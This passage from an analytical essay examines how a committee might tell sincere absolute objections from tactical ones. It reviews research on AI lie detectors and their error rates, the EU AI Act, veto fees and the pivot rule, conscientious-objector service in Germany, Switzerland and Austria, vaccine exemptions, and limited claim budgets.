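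## Whether an AI system can tell sincere claims from tactical ones

A committee with hundreds of claims to judge might hand the job to an AI system. The system could read each objector's written statement, interview him, search for what he has said and done, or ask which of many offers he would accept in exchange for the grove. Most of the research tests how well machines sort lies from truths in written statements.

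### Written statements

Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, were the first to try a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on lie detection. They fine-tuned a small model called FLAN-T5, which means they trained it further, using statements about people's opinions, memories and plans that were labelled as true or false. The fine-tuned model's results were among the best at the time.

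The test that comes closest to judging claims of conscience uses DecOp, a collection of texts in which people wrote what they really thought about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, and also wrote the opposite. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) trained several systems on it. The systems reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. F1 penalizes both missed lies and false accusations. The scores stayed about as high on topics left out of the training data. Two general-purpose models without special training scored at least 0.75 after seeing a few similar examples.

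Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that the systems had learned to recognise insincerity. They built another collection, DEFABEL, in which people argued for claims such as "camels store water in their humps" and separately reported what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim, even if the claim was true. Every type of system did little better than guessing on these arguments. The researchers suspect that the systems succeeded on DecOp because of quirks in how people produced that collection. Another possible explanation is that people give themselves away when they fake a view on abortion but not when they fake one about camels, because they care more about abortion. The researchers accept that higher stakes might leave more traces of deception.

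When they examined a model's mistakes, they found that it often accepted a deceptive statement because the writer had expressed a personal belief. This is a particular problem for a committee because absolute claims consist almost entirely of expressions of personal belief.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four models judged 700 statements, each time following one of seven psychological theories about how liars behave. They were right 54.6% of the time. On 200 true and false opinions about friends, accuracy stayed between 50% and 54% whatever the theory, but the share of statements that the models judged true ran from 12% to 91%. These are the results for three of the theories:

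| What the theory told the model to expect | True opinions judged true | False opinions judged true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are honest | 92% | 91% | 51% |
| Honest accounts contain more details and complications | 42% | 39% | 52% |
| Honest people offer details that others could check | 20% | 15% | 52% |

The theory changed how suspicious the models were but barely improved their ability to tell the two kinds of statement apart. If the same happened with claims about the grove, whoever wrote the system's instructions would in effect decide how many objectors it believed. "No price would be enough" contains no checkable details, so an instruction to look for them would make the system more suspicious of nearly every objector.

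Results across the field are better than this. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 systems and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. That is well above unaided human judgement, which is close to chance, and about the same as trained people achieve with structured methods. But 42% of the reports included were about fake reviews, and fewer than a quarter of the systems had been tested on a new dataset. Those that had were up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate. In earlier studies, accuracy fell to chance when a system trained on false opinions had to judge false statements of intention.

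Large language models that researchers only prompted did slightly worse than older statistical methods. This comparison may be out of date, because the review's literature search ended in March 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since. In Velutharambath and colleagues' tests, though, larger models did not do much better than smaller ones. If a sincere objector and a tactical one would write the same sentence, a more capable model has no extra evidence for telling them apart.

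### A measured accuracy in the grove example

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, report the separate error rates that a committee would need. They trained a language model on 1,536 statements about people's plans for the weekend, half of them false. The writers stood to earn £2 if someone believed their lie. The tool was right 67% of the time, but it caught 81% of the lies and cleared only 53% of the true statements.

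Suppose it did equally well on claims about the grove, and that every objector in 100 votes made an absolute claim. On average its verdicts would be:

| | Claim accepted | Claim refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objectors with a sacred value | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 90 ordinary objectors | 17.3 | 72.7 |

Only 23% of the accepted claims would be sincere, and nearly half the sincere objectors would lose the grove. Compared with honouring every claim, the committee would gain about 580 units for each sacred value it overrode. This is more than the 355 units from always building or from tossing a coin, but less than half the 1,300 from the imaginary examiner who was right 80% of the time about both groups. The tool is therefore useful only to the extent that its skill with weekend plans carries over to sacred values. With the error rates in the middle row of Markowitz and Levine's results, the committee would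 gain about 374 units per value overridden.

A single accuracy figure from a supplier can also mislead a chair. A system that labelled every objector tactical would be right 90% of the time in this example, while rejecting every sincere claim. Loconte and colleagues estimated in their review that the average system would be right 83.6% of the time when nine in ten statements were of the same kind, compared with 90% for always giving the more common answer. The chair needs to know how often the system rejects sincere claims and how often it accepts tactical ones.

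### The labelling problem

To train or test a lie detector, researchers need statements already known to be honest or dishonest. They usually get these statements by telling some participants to lie. Of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 38% relied on such instructions without a way to verify each statement, and only 12% used tasks that allowed full verification.

These examples are a poor match for strategic exaggeration. A participant who fakes an opinion on abortion defends the side he opposes, but an objector who calls the grove priceless because he dislikes traffic noise defends the side he supports and is insincere only about how much he cares. A system could be excellent at spotting people who argue against their own views and still fail to detect the objector's exaggeration.

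Even a perfect lie detector would clear a woman who makes a conditional claim, because she believes what she says. To separate her from people who would never give way, the committee would need training examples with a third label, and researchers have no agreed way to assign one. Her statement may also contain no sign that she would eventually yield.

Velutharambath and colleagues ran into the problem of self-persuasion while building DEFABEL. At first they asked participants what they believed only after the participants had written their arguments. They then realised that writing might have changed participants' minds, much as preparing for a debate changed the beliefs of the debaters studied by Schwardmann and colleagues. In later versions they asked both before and after writing. Asking twice shows whether people changed their minds, but not whether someone who talked himself into a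 belief should count as honest.

Ideally, a committee would label old claims by whether each person would have kept refusing without the reward, but nobody can observe that. It could instead count an objector as sincere if he never gave way, but this would group bluffers whom nobody challenged with people who hold sacred values. It could also use the decisions of draft boards or courts, but a system trained on those would learn to imitate the examiners, including their mistakes. About a quarter of the reports in the review inferred their labels in a similar way, for instance from court decisions or human raters' impressions.

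### When AI helps to write the claim

Committees have often treated a thoughtful letter as some evidence of sincerity, partly because it takes time to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) shows what can happen when that time is no longer necessary, using applications for coding work on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before chatbots were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully.

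After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailoring stopped predicting success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. To isolate the effect of losing this signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

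Some of this carries over to statements of conscience. Saying "this grove is sacred" never took any effort, so AI does not make those words weaker evidence of sincerity. It does weaken the evidence in a long, specific letter that describes individual trees, explains the belief and answers the obvious objections. Someone who merely disliked noise would once have needed several evenings to write such a letter, and can now have it in a minute. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) also found that lies reworded by a language model passed an automated lie detector about nine times in ten.

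The loss is probably smaller than in the job market, because a letter was already a weaker signal of sincerity than a job proposal was of ability. In Galdin and Silbert's model, abler workers find it easier to write a good proposal. People who hold something sacred don't necessarily find it easier to write about, and a fluent letter may show only that its author went to university. American courts have found unrepresented claimants insincere much more often than represented ones, so AI help could even make hearings fairer to sincere people who can't afford a lawyer. A committee that marked down every letter that seemed machine-written would punish these people along with the pretenders. It would do better to give little weight to polish in anyone's letter, and more to anything the objector wrote before the road was proposed.

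### Interviews

An interview gives a machine more evidence, because the examiner can ask questions the claimant hasn't prepared for. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that used transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions. Machine-learning systems classified 69% to 77% of the transcripts correctly, compared with 55% for ordinary people and 59% for experts.

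Asking unexpected questions works better for detecting lies about events than exaggerated claims about values. Someone who invents a trip has to make up details such as the weather and the train, and may make a mistake. An objector who exaggerates his love of a grove he has really visited can describe it without inventing anything. An AI interviewer could ask what he would want done with an oak that fell in a storm, or whether children should be allowed to climb the trees, and a person who had thought about the grove for years might answer more readily. But a sincere person may never have considered either question, and a tactical one can practise beforehand by having a chatbot question him.

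Accuracy in judging interviews also needs to be compared with the share of statements that are true. Markowitz and Levine's models judged interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. In one set of interviews, accuracy ranged from 29% to 74% depending on the theory. But about 84% of the denials in that set were true, so a system that believed every student would have been more accurate than the models were under any theory.

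### Past conduct and varied offers

Markowitz and Levine point out that tests like theirs leave out evidence and confessions, the two best ways of catching a lie. An AI system could supply some of that evidence by searching twenty years of council minutes, local newspapers and planning applications. It might find that the objector once applied to fell a similar wood, or that he wrote about these oaks long before anyone proposed a road. None of the deception studies tested this kind of search, but it has an advantage over judging someone's wording, because the chair can read the documents and the objector can explain them.

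The search could still mislead, because the system may confuse two people with the same name or present a single careless remark as a contradiction. It would also find little about people who keep their beliefs private. Past conduct won't reveal that a claim is conditional if the objector has never before faced a serious sacrifice.

An AI system could easily ask each objector about fifty hypothetical trades, varying the number of trees, the chance of damage and the benefit to the town, and look for inconsistent answers. But the test would have the same weaknesses as when a chair asks the questions. People with no intent to deceive may accept very small risks, as Baron and Leshner's participants did, and a tactical objector can refuse all fifty trades, since he gives up nothing by refusing an imaginary offer. The answers would be more informative if he might actually receive what he was turning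 down.

### How people act on a machine's verdict

A committee would probably treat any verdict from an AI system as advice. In the second part of von Schenk and colleagues' study, 2,040 people each judged one of the statements about weekend plans. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer, and knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

| What the judges saw | Accused the writer of lying | Judged correctly |
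|---|---|---|
| No machine verdict | 19% | 46% |
| A verdict, whether or not they wanted it | 30% | 56% |
| A verdict they had paid 5 pence to see | 58% | 58% |

About a third of the judges who had the choice asked for the verdict. When it was "lie", 85% of them made the accusation, compared with 40% of those who saw the same verdict without asking. The judges who asked don't seem to have been especially suspicious. In another group, the researchers withheld the verdict from those who requested it, and these judges were not significantly more likely to accuse than those who hadn't asked. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the tool may let people shift responsibility for an accusation, although people were also more likely to ask if they thought the tool was better than they were.

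Without the tool, judges accused about 23% of truthful writers of lying. Given the tool's error rates, judges who asked for its verdict and followed it as often as those in the study did would accuse about 43%. A chair who asks an AI system whether an objector is sincere will probably find its answer hard to disregard.

People resist machine accusations of lying, even accurate ones. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 participants statements with verdicts from an invented AI tool, told them it was either 54% or 89% accurate, and asked for their own ratings on a 100-point scale. Participants with the 89% tool rated the statements it called lies an average of 17 points closer to "true" than it had, and those it called true only 3 points closer to "lie". They disagreed most with its most confident "lie" verdicts. The tool alone had a 0.90 chance of rating a random true statement as more truthful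 than a random lie, and participants' corrections lowered this to 0.76. With the 54% tool, their corrections made no clear difference.

Keeping a person in charge therefore does not guarantee better judgements. But these corrections mostly gave people the benefit of the doubt, and a committee that considers felling a sacred grove a worse mistake than losing a road might want that. No existing tool has shown 89% accuracy on claims like these, so real committee members would have more reason to distrust the tool than the participants did.

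### Legal limits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act limits how employers can use AI to judge whether a conscientious objection is sincere. It bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace under the AI Act*. The ban applies to systems that use biometric data. The law firm Freshfields lists facial expressions, posture and typing patterns as examples.

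Sincerity is arguably a matter of intentions more than emotions, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act's ban covers inferring intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes, but the ban itself mentions only emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban. Freshfields reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does cover it. An employer who wants software to judge an employee's sincerity on camera should assume that the ban applies.

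The law firms Lewis Silkin (2025) and CMS both report that the ban does not cover inferring emotions from text alone, because the words are not biometric data. So the ban would not stop an employer from running an employee's written religious statement through a lie detector, although it could if the software also analysed how she typed. The ban also does not cover a committee that questions residents about a grove, since they are not there as employees or students. Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban still counts as high-risk under the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

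The Act's preamble gives as a reason for concern that the expression of emotions varies "considerably across cultures and situations". This concern applies to the grove committee even where the ban does not. A system that expects grief to look a certain way may doubt a sincere objector who speaks about her ancestors' graves in a level voice.

### Questions and documents instead of verdicts

The best reason to use AI is that human examiners are inconsistent. The US Army's approval rate for conscientious objectors varied widely between 2002 and 2006, and nobody knows how much of this was due to differences among the applicants. An AI system with fixed instructions could ask every objector the same questions, in the language he spoke best, and give the hundredth as much attention as the first. It could also compare his answers with thousands of pages that no volunteer committee would have time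 to read. This consistency depends on choosing the instructions carefully and then not changing them, because the instructions greatly affected the answers in Markowitz and Levine's study.

However, nobody could measure how often the system judged sincerity correctly, because there are no known correct answers to compare its judgments with. A biased chair harms objectors in one town, but if many towns used the same system, the same sort of sincere person might lose in all of them. The most calculating objectors could also rehearse with a similar system until it judged them sincere, and a more capable AI would be better at coaching them as well as at assessing sincerity.

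This objection is much stronger against having an AI system judge sincerity than against using it to help people examine claims. Loconte and colleagues suggest in their review that computers could be used to identify theoretically important features of a statement, instead of to decide whether the speaker is lying. A committee could use the system to draft questions and find documents, provided that a person checks each document and the objector can reply to it. The committee should not request a sincerity score, since members may find it hard to ignore. Before the first hearing, the chair can test the system by entering the same case twice, once in an objector's own halting words and once in a lawyer's, and checking whether one version produces harder questions.

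## Making an absolute claim cost something

A committee that can't tell which objectors are sincere can still charge a fee for the veto. A fee of 6 units deters an ordinary objector, who would lose only 5 units if the road were built, but not an objector with a sacred value. Nobody has to judge letters or attend hearings.

### A flat fee

With this fee, the committee makes the same decisions it would make if every objector told the truth. The only loss is the 6 units that the one sincere objector in ten gives up, an average of 0.6 per decision, compared with 31.5 under a free veto that everyone abuses. The 0.6 is wasted only if nobody benefits from it, as when the objector has to queue for hours. If she pays in money and the town spends it on the library, most of it isn't lost.

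A fee of 6 is enough only if every ordinary objector stands to lose no more than 5. Suppose one of them sleeps ten metres from the planned route and would lose 20. He would still accept enough compensation, so his absolute claim would be false, but he would pay 6 to avoid losing 20. He then blocks a road worth 40 to the other four members, which leaves the group 20 units worse off, or 26 if the fee is wasted. A fee of 15 wouldn't stop him either, and a fee of 25 wouldn't stop someone who would lose 30.

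### Charging for the harm to others

The committee has to charge 40 to stop everyone whose loss is smaller than the others' gain. The pivot rule gives this figure. It is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the work behind it between 1961 and 1973. Each member states how many units they would gain or lose from the road, and the committee builds it if the total is positive. The committee then works out what it would have decided without each member's statement. Anyone whose statement changed the decision pays a tax equal to everyone else's net loss from the change.

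Without the objector, the committee would build the road, and the other four would gain 40. If he states a loss below 40, the road goes ahead and he pays nothing. If he states a loss above 40, he stops the road and pays a tax of 40. His statement determines whether he pays the tax, but not how large it is. So if his true loss is *L*, he loses either *L* or 40, and an honest statement always gets him the smaller loss. If he claimed 1,000 when he would lose only 20, he would pay 40 to save 20, and if he claimed 30 when he would lose 200, he would lose 200 instead of paying 40. The rule is strategyproof and still takes account of intensity, which is impossible when statements are free.

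The rule also applies to the supporters. If the objector's loss were 35, the road would go ahead by a margin of 5, and removing any one supporter's 10 would reverse the decision. Each supporter would then pay 5, because the road leaves the other members 5 worse off in total. The committee also can't give the tax to the members, because if the four supporters shared the objector's 40, they could raise it to 60 by claiming to gain 15 each.

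Two members can defeat the pivot rule by exaggerating together. Suppose a second member also dislikes the noise, so that three members would gain 30 in total and two would lose 5 each. If both objectors claim to lose 100, the road is not built. Neither pays any tax, because the other's claim alone would have stopped the road. A chair who uses the rule should expect such joint exaggeration on matters where neighbours campaign together.

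The pivot rule is hardest on people who hold a sacred value but have little to pay with. Someone who can raise only 30 units can't pay 40, however much the grove means to her, and her willingness to pay 30 gets her nothing.

| Objector | Fee of 6 | Tax of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Would lose 5 | Road goes ahead | Road goes ahead |
| Would lose 20 | Pays 6 and stops the road | Road goes ahead |
| Sacred value, can raise 100 | Pays 6 and saves the grove | Pays 40 and saves the grove |
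| Sacred value, can raise only 30 | Pays 6 and saves the grove | Loses the grove |

The choice between the two charges depends on whether the committee minds overriding a sacred value more than losing a good project. The low fee protects nearly everyone with a sacred value, so it is better if objections like the light sleeper's are rare. If such objections are common, the low fee lets the people who make them stop good projects cheaply.

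### Quadratic pricing

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analyse a system in which people can buy as many votes as they want. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on, and the side with more votes wins. Suppose one more vote has a 10% chance of changing the result. Someone who would lose 20 units from the road then gains 2 on average from an extra vote, and someone who would lose 40 gains 4. At *n* votes, buying slightly more costs about 2*n* per vote, so the first person stops at one vote and the second at two. People therefore buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and no other price schedule has this property. This assumes that an extra vote is equally likely to change the result whoever buys it. Lalley and Weyl show that this isn't quite true, but that the outcome still approaches the efficient one as the number of voters grows.

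In a committee of five, the price may offer little protection. If the supporters buy a total of two votes, an objector can outvote them for little more than 4 units, which even someone who would lose only 5 might pay. The supporters could buy more votes to prevent this, but then all the members have to guess what the others will spend.

For an absolutist, nothing can make up for losing the grove, so any increase in the chance of saving it is worth any sum, and she spends everything she has. With 100 units she gets 10 votes and with 25 she gets 5. Her votes then measure the square root of her wealth and do not measure how her attachment compares with anyone else's. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes a variant in which everyone receives the same number of tokens. That removes the advantage of wealth, but she would still spend every token on the grove and have none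 left for other decisions.

### When paying is itself a violation

All these charges rely on sincere objectors paying if they can. Tetlock and colleagues' account of sacred values gives a reason to doubt that they will. If comparing the grove with money damages its sacred value, a woman may refuse to pay a fee of 6 for the same reason she would refuse an offer of 6 million, while the man who would lose 20 has no such objection to paying.

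This could make the fee exclude the people it is meant to protect. Suppose half the sincere objectors refuse to pay on principle, while one in nine ordinary objectors would lose 20 if the grove were felled, and so pays. In 100 votes, 5 of the 10 sincere objectors and 10 of the 90 ordinary ones would pay. Two-thirds of the people who bought protection would have no sacred value at stake, and the committee would fell five groves that somebody held sacred.

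It's unclear how often people would refuse to pay. In the surveys by Ginges and Dehghani and their colleagues, people became angry when someone offered them money to give up a sacred value. Paying to keep one may feel different, since few people would think that a father who pays a ransom has put a price on his daughter. In 1780, Prussia permanently exempted its Mennonite communities from military service in return for 5,000 talers a year. Some people with absolute convictions will evidently accept such an arrangement, though a pacifist community facing an army had little choice. None of the experiments described so far charged people for protecting something they held sacred, so they don't show how people would respond if a committee introduced a fee.

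The pivot rule is probably more offensive than a flat fee, because it openly weighs the grove against the others' convenience and charges the difference. A fee that pays for the hearing, or for looking after the trees, looks less like a purchase. The chair can also ask for time or work instead of money.

### Time and effort

A day spent clearing brambles from the oaks, like a dawn vigil, may be less of a burden for a sincere objector than for someone pretending to object. Work can also produce something useful, whereas a long form or a compulsory wait only takes up people's time.

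Time is more equally distributed than money, but its value varies from person to person. Giving up six Saturday mornings might be a loss of about 6 units for most objectors. For a retired man with nothing planned, it might be a loss of 2, so he would do the work to avoid a loss of 5 even if he held no sacred value. For a nurse who works weekends and has two small children, it might be a loss of 15, if she could come at all.

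The same problem exists with money, though less obviously. The units in the grove example measure benefit, not dollars. If $600 is worth 6 units to a typical resident, it may be worth 1 to a rich one, who would then pay it just to avoid the noise. A fee proportional to income is therefore fairer and also deters false claims better. Prussia also moved in this direction with an edict of 1789 that set the levy at 3% of each objector's own income.

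### Alternative service

The longest-running test of placing a burden on absolute claims comes from countries that let conscientious objectors do civilian work instead of military service, but require them to serve longer. When West Germany was considering this in 1982, the aim was to respect genuine objectors while deterring less serious applicants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *W. Germany tries new tactic to ease process of conscientious objection*.

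Until January 1984, a West German conscientious objector had to persuade a committee in person. A new law then let men who had not yet received call-up papers apply in writing, with a statement of their reasons, a detailed account of their lives and a certificate of good conduct. It also lengthened civilian service from 16 months to 20. The Bundesregierung (1985), West Germany's federal government, reported to parliament that the extra months were the main test of conscience. Officials therefore turned away men who were already exempt from the army, for instance on medical grounds, because applying was no evidence of conscience if a man would never have to do the civilian service.

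Applications fell 27%, from 59,776 in 1982 to 43,875 in 1984. Much of that fall was due to timing, because men who applied before July 1983 kept the shorter service and campaigners urged them to hurry. Some parents applied for their infant sons. Applications reached 68,334 in 1983, and the average for 1983 and 1984 was only 6% below the 1982 figure. In the first half of 1985, when the rush should have mattered less, applications were still 14% lower than in the first half of 1982.

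The government removed the hearing at the same time, which should have increased claims. An earlier German law suggests by how much. For a few months from 1977, under the so-called postcard law, a written declaration was enough. Men made 69,969 applications that year and 39,698 the next, after the examination had returned. The extra four months may therefore have deterred more men than the net fall suggests, because they also had to offset the effect of an easier procedure.

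Switzerland provides a cleaner comparison, because it removed the examination but kept civilian service one and a half times as long as military service. In the first half of 2008, 991 men applied and the authorities refused 3.6% of applicants, according to Swissinfo's *Civilian service boosts numbers*. The examination panel was expensive and approved nearly everyone, so the government abolished it in April 2009. Année Politique Suisse's *Nombre de demandes d'admission au service civil* records 7,213 applications that year, 270% more than the year before, and gives the end of the examination as a notable reason.

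Austria abolished the commission that examined conscientious objectors in January 1992 and lengthened civilian service from eight months to ten in June (*Zeittafel Zivildienst in Oesterreich*, zivildienst.gv.at, 2026). Declarations roughly tripled that year to 12,558, according to an Austrian Parliament document. Some men may have hurried to declare in the five months between the two changes, to avoid both the examination and the longer service.

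| Change | Examination | Length of civilian service | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1984 | Ended for most applicants | From 16 to 20 months | 59,776 in 1982, 43,875 in 1984 |
| Switzerland, 2009 | Ended | Unchanged | About 1,950 in 2008, 7,213 in 2009 |
| Austria, 1992 | Ended | From 8 to 10 months | Tripled to 12,558 |

The Swiss examination caught few people at the hearing. It may have deterred insincere men who expected to fail, but it may equally have deterred sincere men who dreaded explaining their consciences to three strangers, and the numbers would look the same in either case. The Swiss figures do show that requiring one and a half times as much service was not enough, by itself, to keep claims at their old level.

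One reason was a flaw in the formula. The factor of 1.5 applied to the days a man still had to serve, so the extra time shrank as his military service went on. A new conscript with 245 days left faced 368 days of civilian service, 123 more, while a soldier with 40 days left faced 60, or 20 more. Swissinfo reported at the time that more than half of the applications in 2009 came from men who had finished basic training. These men had already carried a rifle, which makes their claims look tactical, although some may have changed their minds because of what they did in training.

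In June 2026 Swiss voters approved a minimum of 150 days for everyone, by 52.5% to 47.5%, according to Le News' *Swiss vote to restrict civilian-service alternative for young men* (2026). The soldier with 40 days left will then face 110 extra days instead of 20. The government hopes that this and other changes will cut admissions from 7,200 a year to 4,000. Swissinfo's *Swiss voters to decide on stricter rules for conscientious objection* reports that the government is also working on bringing back the examination, so it doesn't seem to think the burden alone is enough.

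Events outside the procedure can matter more than either. *Conscription on Its Way to National Service* (Kuhlmann and Lippert, 1994) reports that German applications averaged about 55,000 a year from 1984 to 1987 and about 77,000 from then until 1990, then jumped to 151,000 in 1991. Kuhlmann and Lippert point to the Gulf War, the end of the Cold War and reunification, which added East German applicants. Both kinds of service had also become shorter in 1990. *Germany sees surge in conscientious objectors amid new conscription law* (Schad, 2026) reports 2,656 applications in the first three months of 2026, after a new conscription law, which was more than two-thirds of the total for 2025. An exemption is worth more when the army might actually call people up, so a burden that is high enough in quiet years may be too low when war seems more likely.

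### Vaccine exemptions

American states require children to have certain vaccinations before they start school, but many let parents opt out because of personal beliefs. In California, parents once only had to sign a form, which took less effort than a visit to the doctor. *Convergence on Coercion* describes a 2012 law that required them to get counselling from a medical professional first. In the school year that began in autumn 2014, the first under the new rule, the share of kindergarten children with these exemptions fell by about a fifth, from 3.15% to 2.54%, according to state figures.

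Some of the parents who stopped claiming had probably found the form more convenient than the vaccinations. Others may have changed their minds because a doctor persuaded them during the counselling, not because it was a trouble to arrange. Concern about measles may have contributed too. The governor had also added a box to the form for parents with religious objections, and anyone willing to tick it could skip the counselling.

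Most parents who still claim vaccine exemptions seem to be sincere. *Parental attitudes and perceptions associated with childhood vaccine exemptions in high-exemption schools*, a survey in Arizona, concluded that exempting parents acted out of real belief, not convenience. However, few parents responded, and those who had opted out for convenience were perhaps the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

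After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, California abolished personal-belief exemptions starting in the 2016–17 school year, leaving only medical exemptions, which required a doctor's support. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* compared the state with a weighted combination of other states. It estimated that vaccination coverage rose by 3.3 percentage points, nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 points and medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points. The rise in medical exemptions therefore offset about a sixth of the fall in nonmedical ones.

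Some parents who lost the personal-belief exemption may have found a sympathetic doctor to give them a medical one. Others may have had a real medical reason all along, but signed the personal-belief form because it was quicker and applied for a medical exemption only when they had to. The total doesn't separate these two groups. Parents don't seem to have left the school system instead, since *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no associated increase in homeschooling.

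Unlike California, New York saw no large shift to medical exemptions after it repealed its nonmedical ones in 2019. According to *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake*, 1.0% of pupils in public schools and 4.1% of those in other schools had an exemption of some kind in the year before the repeal. By 2021–22 both figures were 0.2%, too low for many parents to have switched. California's shift was therefore avoidable, and the difference may have depended on how freely each state let doctors decide.

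A committee that charges for one kind of claim needs to check how easily people can make other claims that serve the same purpose. Opponents of the Swiss reform made this point about the army, where a reluctant soldier can still seek a medical discharge. In the grove, if a veto costs 6 units and an appeal about rare newts is free, the veto will attract few false claims, but only because objectors will make false claims about newts instead.

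### Who pays when a burden works

An ordinary objector can avoid the burden by not making an absolute claim, but a sincere claimant can avoid it only by giving up the grove. A burden that works perfectly therefore falls only on the people the procedure exists to protect. This is the best argument for making the burden no heavier than necessary, and for choosing work that the claimant or the town will value.

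The burden on sincere people also depends on their circumstances. A poor objector may be unable to pay a fee, and if the committee refuses her for that reason, it treats her poverty as evidence that she would trade her values for money. Requirements that take time are similarly harder on busy people. A submission to the Austrian Parliament objected that lengthening civilian service would restrict freedom of conscience by selecting against young men with jobs. A student could spare two extra months more easily than an apprentice whose employer was waiting for him, regardless of what either believed about killing.

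Paperwork is hardest on people who don't write easily. In West Germany in mid-1985, a year and a half after the hearings ended, about 40% of applications still arrived incomplete. But the federal government had told officials to ask twice for missing documents before refusing anyone. They rejected 1,657 applications as incomplete, or 3.5% of all those decided. In 93% of these rejections the applicant had sent none of the required documents, so fewer than one in ten could have been for a clumsy or skimpy statement. The government assumed that the men who sent nothing had lost interest. Some probably had, though a man who could barely write might have given up after the second letter.

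A chair can easily copy the German reminders and let a claimant give her reasons aloud to a clerk who writes them down. The chair can also offer a choice between money and work. The choice helps a poor pensioner and a busy nurse, but it also helps pretenders, who will each take the option that burdens them less. The rich man will pay and the retired man will clear brambles. The burden will still deter them only if it exceeds 5 units for each man, so the fee has to rise with income and the work has to take rather more than six Saturdays.

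## Limiting how many absolute claims a party may make

A fee for the veto is hardest on objectors with little money or time to spare. A committee that expects to vote on many roads could instead give every member the same small number of vetoes. A woman with one veto for ten votes could use it on the first road, but then she couldn't veto a later one that ran through the grove where her parents are buried. If she uses it anyway, the others learn, without charging or questioning her, that the first road probably matters more to her than the ones she expects to come.

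### Linking many decisions together

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) work out how much such a limit can achieve. In their simplest example, two people share a yes-or-no decision. For each person, a yes is worth 2, 1, −1 or −2 units compared with a no, and the four values are equally likely. The pair want the person with more at stake to get their way, with a coin toss if they disagree and their stakes are equal. This fails with a single decision because both people will always say their stake is 2.

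Now suppose the pair faces 100 such decisions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Each person receives a budget of statements that matches the known odds. They must state each of the four values exactly 25 times.
2. Both people fill in a statement for every decision.
3. The pair settles each decision as if the statements were true.

With a limit on absolute claims, someone can exaggerate on one decision only by understating their stake on another. Suppose a woman would gain 2 units from one proposal and 1 from a second, and has one strong yes and one mild yes left to allocate. The other person's statements are spread evenly over the four values, so a proposal passes 87.5% of the time if she gives it a strong yes and 62.5% of the time if she gives it a mild yes. The extra 25 percentage points are worth half a unit on the first proposal and a quarter of a unit on the second, so she does best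 by answering truthfully and giving the first proposal the strong yes.

The budget never fits perfectly. By chance she might feel strongly in favour of 28 proposals and have to understate her support for three. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of decisions affected by such misfits shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected a bound in their paper, but the main theorem still holds. Under that theorem, a person who is as truthful as the budget allows can expect close to the intended benefit over many decisions, whatever strategies the others use.

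The procedure works only under demanding conditions. The committee must face many decisions of the same kind, and what someone wants on one must not depend on what they want on another or on what other people want. The committee must also know in advance how often strong cases occur. If the decisions come one after another, members must care about later ones almost as much as the present one, so the procedure would work badly with a member who is moving away next month. With three or more people, allies could coordinate their statements. Jackson and Sonnenschein address this by checking whether a group's statements fit the expected pattern and replacing suspicious ones with randomly generated ones, which a committee of neighbours would be unlikely to accept.

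Their theorem also applies only to finite losses, so it doesn't strictly cover a loss that nothing could make up for. But a person with a sacred value has even more reason to keep a claim in reserve. Simpler allowances can work too. In an experiment by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), students given storable votes tended to use them on the decisions they cared about more.

### An allowance over ten roads

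Suppose the grove committee will vote on ten roads, and each independently has a 10% chance of touching something sacred to a particular objector. She would lose 5 units from each road that doesn't. The chance that no road touches a sacred value is 0.9^10, or 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 39%. If she may make only one absolute claim, she will therefore have too few in the remaining 26% of cases. If she may make two, she will have too few in 7%.

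She will also use any spare claims on roads she merely dislikes, since unused claims are of no use after the tenth vote. The table shows the expected results for 100 such objectors, who face 1,000 votes in total, 100 of which involve a sacred value.

| Claims allowed to each objector | Objectors left short | Sincere claims refused | False claims honoured | Share of honoured claims that are sincere |
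|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 35 | 35 | 65% |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 108 | 46% |
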